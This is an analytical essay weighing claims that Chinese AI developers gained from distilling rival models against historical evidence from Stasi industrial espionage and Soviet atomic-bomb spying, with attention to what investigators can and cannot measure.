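The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of September 2026 describes distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale is evidence of effort rather than of capability gained, and the agencies published no comparison of models trained with and without the material. Even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any one campaign improved a model. The evidence fits the weaker claim that distillation is a useful and sometimes large part of post-training for developers that also do a great deal of their own research.

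The sharpest disagreement is over Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect, given the timing. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on 9 June and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Moonshot had less than eight weeks. That is long enough to add examples to the last stages of training, but not to rebuild a model around them. Both accounts could be right if Moonshot used the data and gained little from it.

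The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading, because it omits the cost of data acquired by distillation. DeepSeek said the figure covers only the final training run. But at least eight of the twelve teacher models that the agencies list came out after V3, so their answers cannot be a hidden cost of that run.

The answers would also have been cheap. At $10 for a million tokens, roughly what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o's output at the time, 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000. DeepSeek would have had to buy 560 billion tokens to spend another $5.6 million. The agencies' point makes more sense if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself. That could be a large sum, but nobody has estimated it.

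The White House had been more cautious in its memo of 23 April. According to Defense One (2026), the memo stated that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* reports that the memo also said such models perform comparably on select benchmarks at lower cost. DeepSeek's Qwen students fit this description, nearly matching R1 on MATH but falling well short on GPQA. This is not a general rule, though. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Opus, and he attributes much of that to Anthropic's distilling one from the other.

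How far a model falls short of its teacher also doesn't measure how much it gained from the transfer. If Alder's model scores 80% and Birch's scores 70%, the shortfall is ten points whether Alder's material raised Birch's score by 15 points or by one.

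## What have opened archives shown about the value of stolen technical knowledge?

The collapse of East Germany and the Soviet Union later allowed researchers to read the records of two states that had organised the theft of technical knowledge. Economists estimate that without its industrial espionage in the West, East Germany's productivity would have been 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's at the end of the Cold War. Most estimates of the time the Soviet Union saved by spying on the American atomic bomb project run from one to three years. Both figures depend on a judgement about what would have happened without the spying, but that judgement is much better informed than any that could be made about an AI developer.

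### The Stasi's register

East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, recruited informants in Western companies, many of them mid-ranking engineers. When an informant delivered scientific or technical information, evaluators entered the date, the source's code name and some keywords in a database, which survived the fall of the regime by luck. It lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. The economists Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate what the spying was worth. Their working paper of the same name (2017) sets out the data and method.

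Some of the files record both a request for technology and what was delivered. In November 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena applied to the Stasi for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. Two informants, code-named Zelter and Joker, delivered chip technology in May, June and September 1988, and the Stasi recorded the application as partly fulfilled. No record this direct is public about any AI developer.

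Most of the items have no such trail, so Glitz and Meyersson worked with totals. They used the keywords to assign items to 16 industrial sectors. About two-thirds of those they could place concerned computers, electronics and office machines. They then compared these totals with each sector's total factor productivity, which is the output it gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. Their main result in the working paper was:

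change in the productivity gap over the next three years = −0.049 × (items received in the past three years per million euros of output) + other factors

The other factors include patenting in both countries, the initial gap, and anything constant within a sector or common to all sectors in a given year. If a sector received 1.4 more items per million euros than usual, its gap with West Germany would shrink by 0.049 × 1.4, or about 7%, over three years.

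### Did the spies go where the need was?

The Stasi may have sent more spies into sectors it expected to fall behind. The gap would then widen where spying was heaviest, and the method would understate the benefit. If it instead favoured sectors that were about to catch up anyway, the method would overstate the benefit. Economists who study hiring face the same selection problem.

Glitz and Meyersson looked for changes in the flow of information that were unrelated to the Stasi's current priorities. They first predicted each sector's flow from the informants already active in 1970 and the subjects those informants covered then, which raised the estimated effect from 0.049 to 0.066. They then used the disappearance of productive informants, who might have retired, lost their jobs or come close to discovery. A sector that lost several of them received less information whether or not the Stasi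 wanted more. This second method gave an effect of 0.121.

The second method would give too high an estimate if West German counterintelligence looked hardest for spies in the industries that were advancing fastest, though Glitz and Meyersson found no sign of this. Neither estimate differed from the first by more than chance could explain, so they kept the lowest. They also repeated the analysis for 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the Stasi's information. In those countries as a group, the flow of stolen information was not significantly related to how fast they caught up with West Germany.

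### What East Germany gained, and what it stopped doing

By the working paper's figures, East German industry was about 35% as productive as West German industry in 1989, and would have been about 33% as productive without the spying, or roughly 6% lower. Applying the published estimate of a 13.3% fall to the same starting point gives 30%. The estimate more than doubled between the two versions of the paper, although both draw on the same archive, so the answer depends heavily on the analysis even when the list of stolen items is nearly complete.

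In computers and electronics, the most heavily targeted sector, East Germany fell further behind despite the spying. Its productivity went from 21% of West Germany's in 1972 to 19% in 1989. The working paper estimates that it would have dropped to 15% without the stolen information, so the widening gap alone doesn't show that the spying failed.

A small share of the items probably produced most of the gain. The Stasi began grading incoming information in 1980 and rated only 2.8% of the graded items "very valuable". Per item, these had more than 70 times the average effect. The pattern is imperfect, since the next grade down showed no clear effect while one of the lowest grades did, and the Stasi graded only 40% of the items. But if the pattern broadly holds, the number of files an engineer copies or exchanges a distiller collects is a poor guide to the gain.

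Sectors that were already close to West Germany's level benefited most. Glitz and Meyersson found no significant effect in the quarter of cases where the gap was widest. They suggest that engineers nearer the frontier were better able to use the information.

Spying also displaced East Germany's own research. Sectors that received 1.4 more items per million euros later filed about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million euros, a drop equal to roughly half the East German average. The historian Kristie Macrakis has argued from the Stasi's files that the effort ultimately failed, because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs and resources went into stealing instead of inventing. Glitz and Meyersson confirm the loss of research but disagree about the overall result. In their simulation, the lost patents cancelled only about a quarter of the benefit from spying. But patents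 are a rough measure of research, and the simulation stops in 1989, so it doesn't capture any later harm from relying on stolen technology.

### What Soviet physicists did with the stolen papers

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018, the historian, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes what Soviet spies had delivered. In the autumn of 1941, Moscow received a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. From late 1944, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, sent information about plutonium and then a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

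The Soviet Union obtained the British report long before using it. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the report was a trap, and the German army was approaching Moscow. Igor Kurchatov, the scientist who came to lead the project, did not see it until late 1942. Stalin made the bomb his highest priority nearly four years after the report arrived, and only after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 and everyone knew that a bomb would work.

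Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) quotes Kurchatov telling an official that the material let the project "bypass many very labor-intensive phases". He was not allowed to tell most of his colleagues where it came from, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and let them do the work. They admired his intuition, and some assumed that another Soviet group had already tackled the same problems. Many learned where his ideas came from only decades later.

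Testimony that a team developed a method independently is weaker evidence than it seems. An engineer at Birch may honestly testify that her team found a method through its own experiments and still be wrong about the source, because a manager who had read Alder's files could have chosen the experiments.

Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British bomb effort, wrote in a 1995 review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books that Yulii Khariton, the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, and his colleagues tested everything for themselves because they could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable. Khariton told Holloway that they had copied the American design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

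Some of the overlap arose without spying. In 1941, before they could have seen any secret report, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich used a paper that Peierls had openly published in 1940 to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material. Peierls and Otto Frisch built on the same paper when they alerted the British government to the possibility of a bomb. Without dated documents from both countries, a historian could easily have assumed the Soviet figure was stolen.

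### How much time did the spying save?

The answer depends on when the Soviet Union would have tested a bomb without its spies:

| Source of the estimate | First Soviet bomb without spying | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Archive, an American research institute | Not given | 1 or 2 years |
| Carnegie Quarterly's account of Holloway's book | 1951 or 1952 | About 1 to 3 years |
| American intelligence forecast, September 1949 | Mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years |
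| Arthur Compton, an American physicist, in 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 | 3 to more than 20 years |

Only the first two are estimates of what would have happened without spying. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* reports the third, which analysts repeated three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* quotes Compton's. These last two forecasts came from people who misjudged Soviet science and industry, and most of the surprise in 1949 came from that mistake. A leading AI company that blames theft when a rival catches up surprisingly fast may likewise have misjudged the rival.

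Soviet leaders saw their atomic bomb as late. Kurchatov had first promised it for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss that date.

The estimates also differ because historians have to decide what was holding the project back. In 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would find enough uranium. Khariton said that, according to Kurchatov, 100 tons of uranium oxide seized in Germany saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Engineers later had to shut the first plutonium reactor for a year. Suppose the plutonium would have taken 48 months whatever the designers knew, and the design took 30 months with Fuchs's help. If the design would have taken 60 months without him, he saved only 12 months, because the bomb still had to wait for the plutonium. If it would have taken 45 months, he saved nothing. The real calculation is harder because his reports also helped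 with plutonium itself. Even so, the example is a reason to doubt that a stolen training recipe is worth much to a developer that is waiting for chips.

Peierls pointed out that the Soviet crash programme to build an atomic bomb took about four years, much the same as the American one. The Soviet Union had the stolen papers, an official American history called the Smyth Report, and the knowledge that a bomb would work. But the country was also devastated and had a smaller industrial base, so the comparison cannot show what the spying alone contributed.

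### When the stolen design was wrong

The Soviet hydrogen bomb program came closer to a controlled experiment. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American design, and the Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the problem, but only Zeldovich's group saw the intelligence. Andrei Sakharov, in Igor Tamm's group, came up with a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. According to Physics Today (1996), Fuchs's information did not provide the basis for a workable bomb, and Soviet physicists found the equivalent of the successful American design only in early 1954, once it was clear that the earlier approach was not worth pursuing.

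The stolen material may therefore have slowed the Soviet Union down. The two groups were not fully separate, since Peierls reports that Tamm's group began by checking Zeldovich's calculations. But the case shows that stolen material can set a rival back, even when the rival undoubtedly received it and worked from it for years. A stolen log of training experiments could mislead its reader in the same way if the owner later found its conclusions were wrong.

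Documents also leave out skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, examined the history of how nuclear weapons spread and designers' recollections, and concluded that weapon design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If everybody stopped designing weapons and trained no successors, they argue, the weapons would in an important though qualified sense be "uninvented", and a country that later started again would partly have to reinvent them instead of simply copying. This fits the Soviet experience, in which Khariton's team had a detailed description of a bomb that had worked but still had to repeat much of the research to learn how to make one.

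### What an AI investigator lacks

| Record | East German spying | Soviet bomb | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of what arrived | The Stasi's database | Agents' reports, many now published | Providers' private logs, for distillation only |
| Dates | Receipt of each item | Main deliveries, decisions and tests | Requests, hires and releases, but rarely the first use |
| Outcome | Productivity in 16 sectors over 20 years | A successful test | Public benchmark scores |
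| Receiver's own opinion | Grades for 40% of items | Kurchatov's written assessments | Nothing public |

The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody outside a developer has a record of what new employees told their colleagues or which leaked files its staff opened. Even good archives are incomplete on such transfers. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that historians had only just identified Oscar Seborer, who passed on information about the American bomb between 1944 and 1946.

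Outcomes are the one thing AI investigators have fairly good data on, because new models come with scores in programming, mathematics and other skills. A provider could compare these skills as Glitz and Meyersson compared industrial sectors, checking whether a rival caught up fastest in the skills for which it had collected the most answers. But the result would be much less certain than theirs, which covered 16 sectors over two decades, because there are few developers and each releases only a few models a year.

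AI methods also go out of date faster. The American design of 1945 was still worth copying in 1949, whereas Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some AI insights stay useful for weeks. A stolen method saves a rival at most the time it would have taken to find the method or read about it elsewhere, minus the time needed to put it to use. If Alder's settings would have become public after nine months and Birch needs four months to test them, stealing them saves Birch at most five months. The Stasi took about four months on average to grade items it did not grade on arrival, and Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about as long.

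Gains faded in East Germany too. Glitz and Meyersson's estimates imply that about half of any boost to a sector's productivity disappeared within three years, because sectors that were further behind tended to catch up faster anyway. A 7% boost would have shrunk to 3.5%. If an advantage in AI halved every six months instead, the same boost would shrink to about 0.1% after three years. One engineer's stolen files would then matter less than an ongoing source, such as an employee who still works at the other company or lasting access to its newest model.
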